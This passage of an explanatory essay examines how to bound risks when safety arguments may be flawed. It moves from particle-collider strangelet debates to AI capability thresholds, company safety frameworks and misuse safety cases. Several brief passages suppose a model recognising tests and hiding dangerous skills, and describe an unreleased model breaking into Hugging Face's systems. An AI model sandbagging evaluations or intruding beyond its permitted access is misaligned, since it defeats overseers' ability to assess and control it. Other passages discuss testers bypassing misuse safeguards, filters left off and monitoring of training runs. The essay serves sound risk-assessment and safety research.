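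If a flawed argument meant certain catastrophe, the formula would be the same as the one for an expert's confidence without data. Ord and colleagues assume a lower probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This is more realistic for strangelets, because most mistakes in a physics paper would not mean that the Earth will be destroyed. But this probability is hard to estimate, and the risk estimate depends directly on it. If it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated risk rises to 1 in 10,000.

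Lowering the calculated risk makes little difference once most of the overall risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the overall risk by only 0.1%.

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues therefore consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake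 in each simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 20 such calculations would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one mistake, not counting any flaws in its theory or model.

In the collider debate, Kent mistakenly doubled Busza's most cautious limit in his published paper, and he corrected it in 2015. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, also gives the doubled figure. This error was harmless, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly official safety assessments can fail, even when they are thorough and costly.

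When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, nearly any doubt about the argument raises the overall estimate, because the true risk can be only slightly lower than reported but could be much higher. When the reported risk is 10%, doubt about the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower.

A second argument helps, but much less if both can fail for the same reason. Kent points out that the evidence from the Moon about strangelets depends partly on the same theory used to argue that they are not dangerous, so an error in the theory could undermine both arguments.

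### AI systems that have not yet shown a danger

AI developers use similar arguments when they conclude that a model is safe because it failed at dangerous tasks in tests, or because nobody has reported an incident. Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out a cyberattack 300 times and it never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, the evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 attempts only about 5% of the time.

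Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests failed to bring out the model's real ability, perhaps because the evaluators gave it poor tools, and that in this case it would succeed half the time. Taking 1% as the success rate if the tests are sound, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%.

With 30,000 clean attempts instead of 300, the first term would almost disappear, but the total would still be about 2.5%. Extra attempts do not reduce the doubt about the tests, because inadequate tests would produce the same clean results. The limit depends mainly on the assumption that the evaluators brought out everything the model can do. They could test this directly by giving the model better tools, training it on similar tasks or asking another team to try.

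As with strangelets, evaluators should ask whether a property that makes a model more dangerous also weakens the evidence from tests. An ability to write malicious code may not, since a model that uses it openly would fail the tests. An ability to recognise tests and hide dangerous skills would weaken the evidence badly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is harmless, an 8% chance that it is dangerous and shows it, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous and hides it. Enough clean tests would rule out a model that shows its danger, and the chance of one that hides it would rise to 2/92, or about 2.2%. The total chance that the model is dangerous would then have fallen from 10% to 2.2%, but more tests of the same kind could not lower it further.

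A claim based on an absence of incidents depends on other premises, such as how likely people are to notice an incident. If no one has noticed an incident in a million uses of a system, the 95% upper limit is about 3 incidents per million uses, assuming people would notice every incident. If they would notice only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per million, or up to 3,000 incidents a year at 100 million uses a year.

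The limit also assumes that future use will resemble past use. This is often doubtful for AI, because developers release new models frequently and people give more capable models harder and more sensitive tasks. An old model's record counts in full for a new one only if the new one is certainly no more dangerous, which would still have to be shown for a more capable model. A record of minor incidents is also little help in estimating the risk of a rare disaster that has had few chances to occur.

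### Deciding with an imperfect limit

A critic can always imagine another hidden flaw, such as a new kind of strangelet or another way for an AI to evade tests. If that were enough to reject a safety argument, no new technology could be approved. Rejecting every such argument would not settle what to do, because keeping a collider switched off or a model unreleased has its own downsides, and estimates of those may rest on equally weak evidence.

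Ord and colleagues reply that the possibility of a flaw never disappears but can become small enough to accept, given the stakes. A second study is worth doing for an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, but not for the same chance of a house fire. Kent thought the worry that strict limits would stop progress was premature until someone made a careful case for it, with specific examples of risks that would cause the problem. He thought more theoretical work on RHIC, perhaps with a series of cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the limits on its risk a great deal. He accepted that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

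Decision makers can also use an argument to support a weaker claim. At Sizewell B, regulators could accept a limit ten times weaker for the software because there was a second protection system. Decision makers can also approve a small amount of use at first. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a few cars and adds more as the record of safe driving grows. For the system with 10,000 clean trials and a 90% chance of near-perfection, the worst-case chance of failure is 2.6% over the next 10,000 trials but about 0.4% over the next 1,000. A regulator could approve the 1,000 and then reassess the risk.

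Starting small works only if an early failure would be noticeable and do limited harm. A crash involving one of ten cars meets both conditions, and so might a failed cyber attack by an AI model in a closed test network. A strangelet that consumed the Earth would not, so the argument for running the collider has to be good enough before the first collision that could produce one.

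## Capability thresholds for AI models

A model that reaches a capability threshold should get stronger safeguards than one that falls just short. This complicates worst-case estimates, because the more capable model can then pose less risk.

### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with thresholds for several kinds of danger. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company still used it to classify a new model in September.

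| | Domains with thresholds | What should follow when a model crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The company's own planned safeguards, with stricter ones recommended for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
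| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Safeguards, and a safety case that an internal body must approve before broad release |

The companies set thresholds in different domains, so a model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else could cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind without crossing any of Anthropic's four. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation, while *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework.

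None of the three companies relies on a single exam score. Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or lead to too much caution. It now weighs automated tests, exercises with experts and other evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process, which starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

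Crossing a threshold does not guarantee that the recommended safeguards will be in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not adequately protect a model before the model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from recommendations for the industry that it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

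A developer can also hold back models even when no threshold requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Pausing release limits misuse by outsiders, but it does less about misaligned AI and automated research, since those dangers can come from models that only the company's staff use.

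### Models that developers cannot rule out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

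Before it had a firmer result, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules, and monitored the model for risky actions. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025. It activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop weapons. Its lower biology threshold, CB-1, addresses that concern. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop *novel* weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

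Anthropic has handled doubt about the CB-2 threshold differently. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. For Mythos 5.1 it reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biology safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic's policy began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the current version, Anthropic discusses whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold, so a doubtful case could pass now that would have failed under the older standard.

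Google DeepMind applies some safeguards as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical capability level. This makes protection less dependent on deciding exactly when a model has reached that level.

### Why the more capable model can be safer

Suppose a model just below a threshold has a hazard of 4, in arbitrary units, and no safeguards. A slightly more capable model just above the threshold has a hazard of 5, but its safeguards block 90% of the harm. The risk drops from 4 to 0.5, then rises again as models improve:

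| Hazard without safeguards | Share blocked | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 50 | 90% | 5 |

The risk does not return to 4 until the hazard reaches 40. An analyst who doesn't know how capable the next model will be might cautiously assume a hazard of 20, include the safeguards such a model would have, and report a risk of 2. The much weaker model just below the threshold has twice that risk.

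The analyst can get a valid upper bound by finding the highest risk on each side of the threshold and taking the larger. If the hazard could be anything up to 20, this bound is 4. Assuming the highest hazard and no safeguards also gives a valid bound, but that bound is 20, five times as high as necessary.

This assumes that the developer classifies each model correctly. If testers wrongly place the model with a hazard of 5 below the threshold, its risk is 5 instead of 0.5. With a 20% chance of that mistake, the expected risk is

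0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4,

nearly three times the figure for a correctly classified model. Actual and perceived danger therefore need separate inputs here too.

The drop in risk at a threshold is often smaller in practice, because a model below it may already have the safeguards for a lower one. If the old safeguards block 80% of the harm just below the threshold and the new ones block 90% just above it, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Anthropic's biology thresholds work this way. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as the CB-1 ones to a wider set of uses, so a model just below CB-2 has the CB-1 protections but not the wider coverage.

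A model without the highest classification can still do serious damage. In mid-2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model did not have OpenAI's Critical designation, which the company first gave to a different model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring at the time focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools.

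### Safeguards that start early

Applying safeguards early lowers the real risk of every model they cover, so the drop in risk at a threshold is not a reason to delay them. If the developer in the example sets the threshold just above a hazard of 2, the model with a hazard of 4 has a risk of 0.4 instead of 4, and the highest risk below the threshold falls to 2. But merely *assuming* that a model has crossed the threshold may mean counting safeguards that nobody has installed.

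After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI started one of its safeguards earlier. It now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, not Critical. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

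Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work with dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. If almost all the requests it stopped blocking were harmless, the loss of protection was small. But a risk model that assumes the safeguards have a fixed effectiveness would not reflect the change.

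Multiplying the hazard by the share a safeguard is supposed to let through would also miss periods when the safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are not the general public, so the number of chats is a poor guide to the added risk. Even so, an analyst should check whether a safeguard is running before making this calculation.

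### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Any difference in risk between them must therefore come from their safeguards and users.

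Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model, and Fable's safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. If the application process for Mythos lets in two such people and nothing stops them afterwards, Fable is the riskier product. If it lets in 20, Mythos is. (These numbers are invented.)

An analyst who combined Fable's open access with an assumption of no safeguards would count 1,000 successful misusers. Anthropic offers no such product, but the combination would exist if someone stole the model and published it. Whether the analyst has overestimated the risk therefore depends on how well Anthropic protects the model from theft and how hard Fable's safeguards are to get around.

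### The judgement on the higher biology threshold

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two difficult scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. In that scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

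Mowshowitz asks what score would have triggered the threshold. He expects a sudden jump at some point, when someone overcomes the ways these models fail, and he is not convinced that the method will detect it in advance.

A calculation shows how such a step could happen. Suppose a project needs four skills, and a model's chance of success is 90% on three of them and 5% on the fourth. If the skills are independent, the project succeeds about 4% of the time. If a new model or a clever user raises the fourth to 60%, the project succeeds about 44% of the time. Until then, evaluators would have seen little change in feasibility, even as the other three skills improved.

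Tests can also become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in ability. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent look at the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on exercises that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

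Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, automated research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for the overall pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because it does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

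In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. For example, a model would not cross it if AI doubled the pace of progress while other factors halved it. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement. This makes sense for predicting acceleration, but it means that AI could be contributing a lot even if no model has crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found it inadequately supported.

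### Test scores and help in the laboratory

CB-1 is about real help to people with basic training, which written tests measure only indirectly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed a core set of tasks, but the difference was not significant. An analyst who assumed that high scores on biology tests translate directly into laboratory success would have greatly overestimated how much these models helped.

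However, the trial does not rule out that AI helps somewhat. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.2 and tested novices, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams.

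The trial had a comparison group but tested old models. The Mythos exercise tested a new model, but its figures for time saved are the opinions of participants and graders.

### A deliberately dangerous version

Safeguards that a company runs around its model do not help if the model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and retrain it. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe retraining the model on hacking challenges and on biology tasks with access to web browsing.

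The retrained versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both domains. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study tested the model with high capability and no safeguards, so its result did not depend on protections that attackers could remove. But the result is an upper limit only if no attacker can retrain the model better than OpenAI did. Training methods and tools improve, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The comparison with o3 also shows only that the model was below the threshold, and a model below the threshold can still add risk.

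### Moderate abilities in combination

Separate thresholds can hide a large total risk, just as ten hazards can each pass a 1% limit and together be far more likely than that to cause a loss. They can also miss a model that is moderately good at several things. Suppose an attack needs three independent steps: deceiving an employee, breaking into a computer system and solving a technical problem. An unaided attacker has a 10% chance at each. A developer tests the three skills separately and sets a threshold at 50% for each:

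| Model | Chance of success at each step | Threshold crossed? | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 10%, 10% | – | 0.1% |
| Specialist | 90%, 10%, 10% | Yes | 0.9% |
| Generalist | 40%, 40%, 40% | No | 6.4% |

The generalist crosses no threshold, but the attack is seven times as likely to succeed with its help as with the specialist's, even before counting any safeguards the specialist would get. The numbers are invented, and the specialist would be more dangerous for an attack with only one difficult step.

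The frameworks take some combinations of capabilities into account. CB-2 covers the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon, which requires many skills. Anthropic includes automated research partly because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Google DeepMind has merged its misalignment and AI research domains, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But none of Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's three categories covers moderate ability in several areas at once, such as hacking, biology and persuasion. Mowshowitz objects more generally in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers.

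Anthropic promises to assess the overall risk as well as each threat, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but its policy gives no method for combining the separate assessments. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses overall risk more explicitly. Developers who sign it must set criteria for each systemic risk they identify, normally as tiers of capability, and explain how these criteria ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, for example in case tests understate a model's ability. The code gives no formula for the overall risk, so a developer could still judge it acceptable because each separate risk is acceptable.

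Developers have good reasons to keep thresholds separate. Anthropic says that thresholds for specific capabilities let it target its safeguards, and that these thresholds do not naturally fall into general levels. Different dangers also need different defences. For example, filters on a public product may stop a novice who wants help with a weapon, but they do little to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging research inside the company. Some abilities are also easier to measure than others, which is one reason Anthropic's tests of automated research focus on AI research rather than energy or robotics.

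These are reasons to test for and protect against each danger separately, but a developer can also estimate the total remaining risk, or give a model tasks that require several moderate abilities at once. The harder problem is that developers mostly describe the remaining risks in words such as "low" and "very low" rather than in numbers that can be added up.

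## Pessimistic inputs in AI safety cases

A developer can replace a word such as "low" with a number by calculating how much harm a model adds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help people with little expertise cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the assistant lacks this ability, so it argues that safeguards keep the added harm below a set threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year.

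### How the model calculates added harm

Let a be the number of misuse attempts per year and D the expected damage from a successful one. An attempt counts only if someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 works on it for more than two weeks. After t days of work, the chance of success is N(t) with no assistant, U(t) with an unprotected assistant and S(t) with a safeguarded one. Then

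added harm = a × D × average of [S(t) − N(t)],

where the average covers the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend.

In this model, safeguards work by costing a misuser time. Suppose someone makes Q requests a day. In s days with the unprotected assistant, they would make Qs requests. With the safeguards on, they need a further E(Qs) days to get the same requests answered, so they reach the same chance of success later:

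S(s + E(Qs)) = U(s).

Many people will have given up by then, which is how the safeguards reduce harm. The inputs come from three kinds of evidence:

| Input | Source of the estimate | Change that raises added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, a | Experts | Up, if S is above N |
| Damage per success, D | Experts | Up, if S is above N |
| Time people will spend, t | Experts | Depends on N and S |
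| Success with no assistant, N | Experts | Down, if U stays fixed |
| Success with an unprotected assistant, U | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | Up |
| Requests per day, Q | Experts, using the same tests | Depends on what U measures |
| Extra time the safeguards cost, E | Paid testers who try to get past them | Down |

The developer makes E pessimistic by hiring testers who are more skilled than the expected misusers, have at least the same resources, and earn bonuses for success. The testers may also take the requests in whatever order is easiest, while a real misuser would need the answers in a useful order.

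Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the safeguards failing suddenly and completely. With their example inputs, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the threshold.

The paper describes its model's simplifying assumptions as "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". It also warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. An appendix therefore offers less pessimistic versions of several choices, most of which require more work on how misusers would behave.

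### Which directions are fixed

For two inputs, the harmful direction is always the same. A more useful unprotected assistant never lowers S, and neither do safeguards that take less time to bypass. The testers' advantages therefore push the estimate toward higher risk.

The number of attempts and the damage are both multiplied by a difference, so increasing either one lowers the risk estimate when that difference is negative. The difference can be negative because Clymer and colleagues assume that people keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. A real misuser could stop using the assistant, so an analyst could reasonably replace a negative difference with zero.

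The seemingly cautious assumption that people are already quite capable without AI can lower the estimate of added harm, because N appears in the formula only with a minus sign. If experts estimate U separately, a higher N lowers the added harm. If they instead estimate that the assistant doubles the chance of success, the added chance is N up to 50% and 1 − N beyond that. It is largest when N is 50% and falls to 10 percentage points when N is 90%.

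Assuming more persistence does not always raise the estimate of added harm either. Suppose the chance of failure halves every 12 months without the assistant and every 6 months with it. The assistant then adds 13 percentage points to the chance of success after 3 months, 25 after 12 months and 6 after 48 months. An analyst who cautiously assumed that everyone persists for four years would calculate less than a quarter of the highest added harm, because most people would have succeeded by then without the assistant. If the misuse is so difficult that success stays unlikely throughout, the longest time still gives the highest estimate.

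The request rate, Q, is the most confusing input. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound on it to keep the case conservative, but in their equation a higher Q can lower the risk estimate. Suppose someone works for 90 days, the safeguards add a tenth of a day to each request, and the chance of success with the unprotected assistant rises by one percentage point every 30 days. Without any assistant, the chance of success would be 0.5% after 90 days.

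| Requests per day | Equivalent days with the unprotected assistant | Chance of success | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 2% | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 30 | 1% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 15 | 0.5% | 0 |

More requests mean more delay, and U does not account for the extra answers because it depends only on time. If success depended on the number of answers instead, more requests would raise the chance of success. In 90 days, this person could get 300 answers at 5 requests a day and 600 at 20. Raising Q from 5 to 20 therefore halves the chance of success if the model is read as depending on time, and doubles it if the model is read as depending on the number of answers. The recommendation makes sense on the second reading. A high rate also makes part of the testing stricter, because testers get more answers before the developer repairs a weakness. But an analyst who raises Q has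 to reconsider U as well.

The number of attempts causes a different problem, because the formula uses the same number with and without the assistant. Suppose the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and the better odds double the attempts from 100 a year to 200. Expected successes rise from 1 to 3, so the assistant adds 2. The formula gives an increase of 0.5 with 100 attempts and only 1 with the pessimistic 200, because it assumes there would also be 200 attempts without the assistant. The analyst needs two separate inputs, with a high value for attempts with the assistant and a low value for attempts without it.

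The outline of the safety case lists "Expert assessment" as the evidence that the model's assumptions are conservative. Experts may well be right about which direction is conservative for most of the assumptions, but these examples are hard to settle by intuition.

### When larger misuse is easier to notice

The model also treats the damage from a success as independent of the chance of success. In practice, larger misuse may be easier to notice and stop. As an illustration, let H be the harm from misuse that nobody stops, and let e^(−H/2) be the chance that nobody notices it in time. The expected harm is H × e^(−H/2):

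| Size, H | Chance that nobody notices | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.07 |

The slope is (1 − H/2) × e^(−H/2), so the maximum is at H = 2. If 10 is the largest size the analyst considers, the "worst case" of 0.07 is less than a tenth of the true maximum. It is also well below 0.38, the average for sizes spread evenly from 0 to 10. Treating size and detection as separate inputs and taking the worst of each gives 10, which is a valid upper bound but nearly 14 times the true maximum.

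The formula is invented, and the result depends on how quickly detection improves with size. If the chance of going unnoticed were e^(−H/20), the largest size would be the worst after all. But a misuser who understood the trade-off would choose the worst size, so an analyst can't dismiss that size as unlikely.

Detection also matters for the simulated failure of the safeguards. Suppose a complete failure adds 12 units of harm a year. If the developer corrects it after a month, it does 1 unit of harm. A partial failure that adds 3 units a year and goes unnoticed for a year does 3. The most abrupt failure need not be the worst one, just as the reactor pumps were most dangerous if they stopped late. Continuous testing reduces this danger if the testers also find the partial failures.

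### Confidence in a chain of claims

A safety case can have the right inputs and still fail because one of its claims is false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which analysts check an argument's logic and then search for reasons to doubt it before assigning probabilities.

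The example is part of a safety case that an AI system could not cause serious harm through cyber attacks. Its claim is that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. Seven judgements support this claim. Each of the three steps has two, one about what the evidence shows and one about whether it is relevant. The seventh is that the steps follow each other without delay.

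If the judgements are independent, the confidence that all seven are right is the product of the separate confidences. For 95% overall, each must be at least 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same requirement, 1 − 0.05/7. The methods differ more when confidence is low. With invented figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence on the three steps, and some further doubt about its relevance, multiplying gave an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding the doubts gave an overall confidence of zero.

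Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts doesn't require it, because by the Fréchet bounds the combined doubt can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success may underestimate the probability that all three succeed here, because the same staff and budget may support them all, making them more likely to succeed together.

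The result can also be too pessimistic because every extra claim carries some doubt, so a developer who sets out an argument thoroughly can end up with a lower score than one who leaves steps unstated. Barrett and colleagues report that the creators of Assurance 2.0 put little weight on the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments. Practitioners are more sceptical still. Of 19 interviewed for an earlier study, 13 had a negative view of such calculations and one had a positive view.

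Risk can be high even when an analyst is confident in a claim. As with the reactor's shutdown software, a 5% chance that the claim is false can account for most of the expected harm, so the analyst still has to consider how much harm would follow if it were false.

### Assumptions that cannot all be true

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of possible flaws, including incompatible assumptions in separate safety cases. For example, a developer might write one case about misuse by customers and another about sabotage by its own AI agents. The misuse case assumes that staff will review 700 suspicious conversations a day, and the sabotage case assumes that the same staff will review 600 suspicious actions a day. If the staff can review only 1,000 items a day, they can meet either assumption but not both.

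Contradictory assumptions can make the total too low when they are favourable, as with the two claims on the reviewers' time. Pessimistic assumptions can contradict each other without causing this problem. Suppose one case assumes that all misusers are skilled and patient, while another assumes that they are all clumsy and impulsive. If each assumption is pessimistic for its own case, both limits hold and their sum is higher than necessary. A cross-check should therefore start with everything the cases count on to reduce harm.

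An assumption can be pessimistic in one part of a safety case and favourable in another. For example, a developer might assume that a model is extremely capable when estimating how much it helps misusers. If the developer also uses that model to detect misuse, the same assumption makes detection look more effective. To get an upper bound on the risk, the developer would have to assume high capability when estimating the help and low capability when estimating detection.

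*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises splitting a system into separate safety cases, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at others. More broadly, it argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Many AI cases start from a finished model and rely on tests having found nothing wrong with it, which would not be enough on its own to certify an aircraft engine.

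They warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case is merely used to justify a decision that the developer has already made. The misuse case avoids part of this criticism, because the developer keeps testing after release and has to act on the results. But it starts with a model that already has the dangerous ability, so the developer never has to explain whether different training data could have prevented that. No choice of inputs for the finished model would show this.

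Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind AI safety cases are rigorous, and they want developers to keep them as one part of a longer process. In their own example, they argue from evidence gathered during development, at release and afterwards. The example covers only two hazards, and deciding which hazards belong in such a case still takes judgement.

### Modelling how the inputs depend on each other

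Two December 2025 papers by researchers at SaferAI propose modelling how harm happens before arguing that a system is safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that a safety case needs only enough evidence to support its conclusion, so the people writing it need not map every route to harm. They may also replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can. A separate risk model could supply the missing routes, and the developer could then use its results as evidence in the safety case.

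They recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the analyst adds skill to the diagram and connects it to each of them. If the reason for a link is unclear, the analyst can still represent the link with a *copula*, which describes mathematically how quantities vary together without explaining why.

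Murray and colleagues describe such a method in detail. Experts first give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate for each parameter, and say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers as a group, then revise them. A computer draws a value for every parameter, calculates the risk and repeats this many times. Each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, those pessimistic estimates stay together. The 2022 essay on AI catastrophe mixed different people's answers, which lost the link between each person's estimates.

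The researchers left out some important links for simplicity. They note that if evaluators failed to bring out a model's full abilities, every risk estimate that used the evaluation results would be too low. They expect that the chance of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if they included it. The same doubt limited what 30,000 clean tests could show in the earlier example.

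### Searching for the worst combination

As with the scheduling systems, random draws can show that a supposed upper limit is too low. In the detection example, an analyst who draws 20 random sizes between 0 and 10 has about a 93% chance of including at least one with an expected harm above 0.7. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand that expected harm is highest at intermediate sizes.

An optimiser can find the worst combination more directly. It starts from some set of inputs, changes them, keeps the changes that raise the risk, and repeats. Starting at H = 10, it would lower H to 2. If the risk has several peaks, the optimiser may stop at a low one, so the analyst should run it from many starting points.

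To get an upper bound from the highest value found, the analyst also needs to know how fast the risk can change between the points tested. In the detection example, the risk never changes by more than 1 per unit of size. If the analyst tests every tenth of a unit, each possible size is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the maximum can't be more than 0.05 above the highest result. This gives an upper bound of 0.79, close to the true maximum of 0.74.

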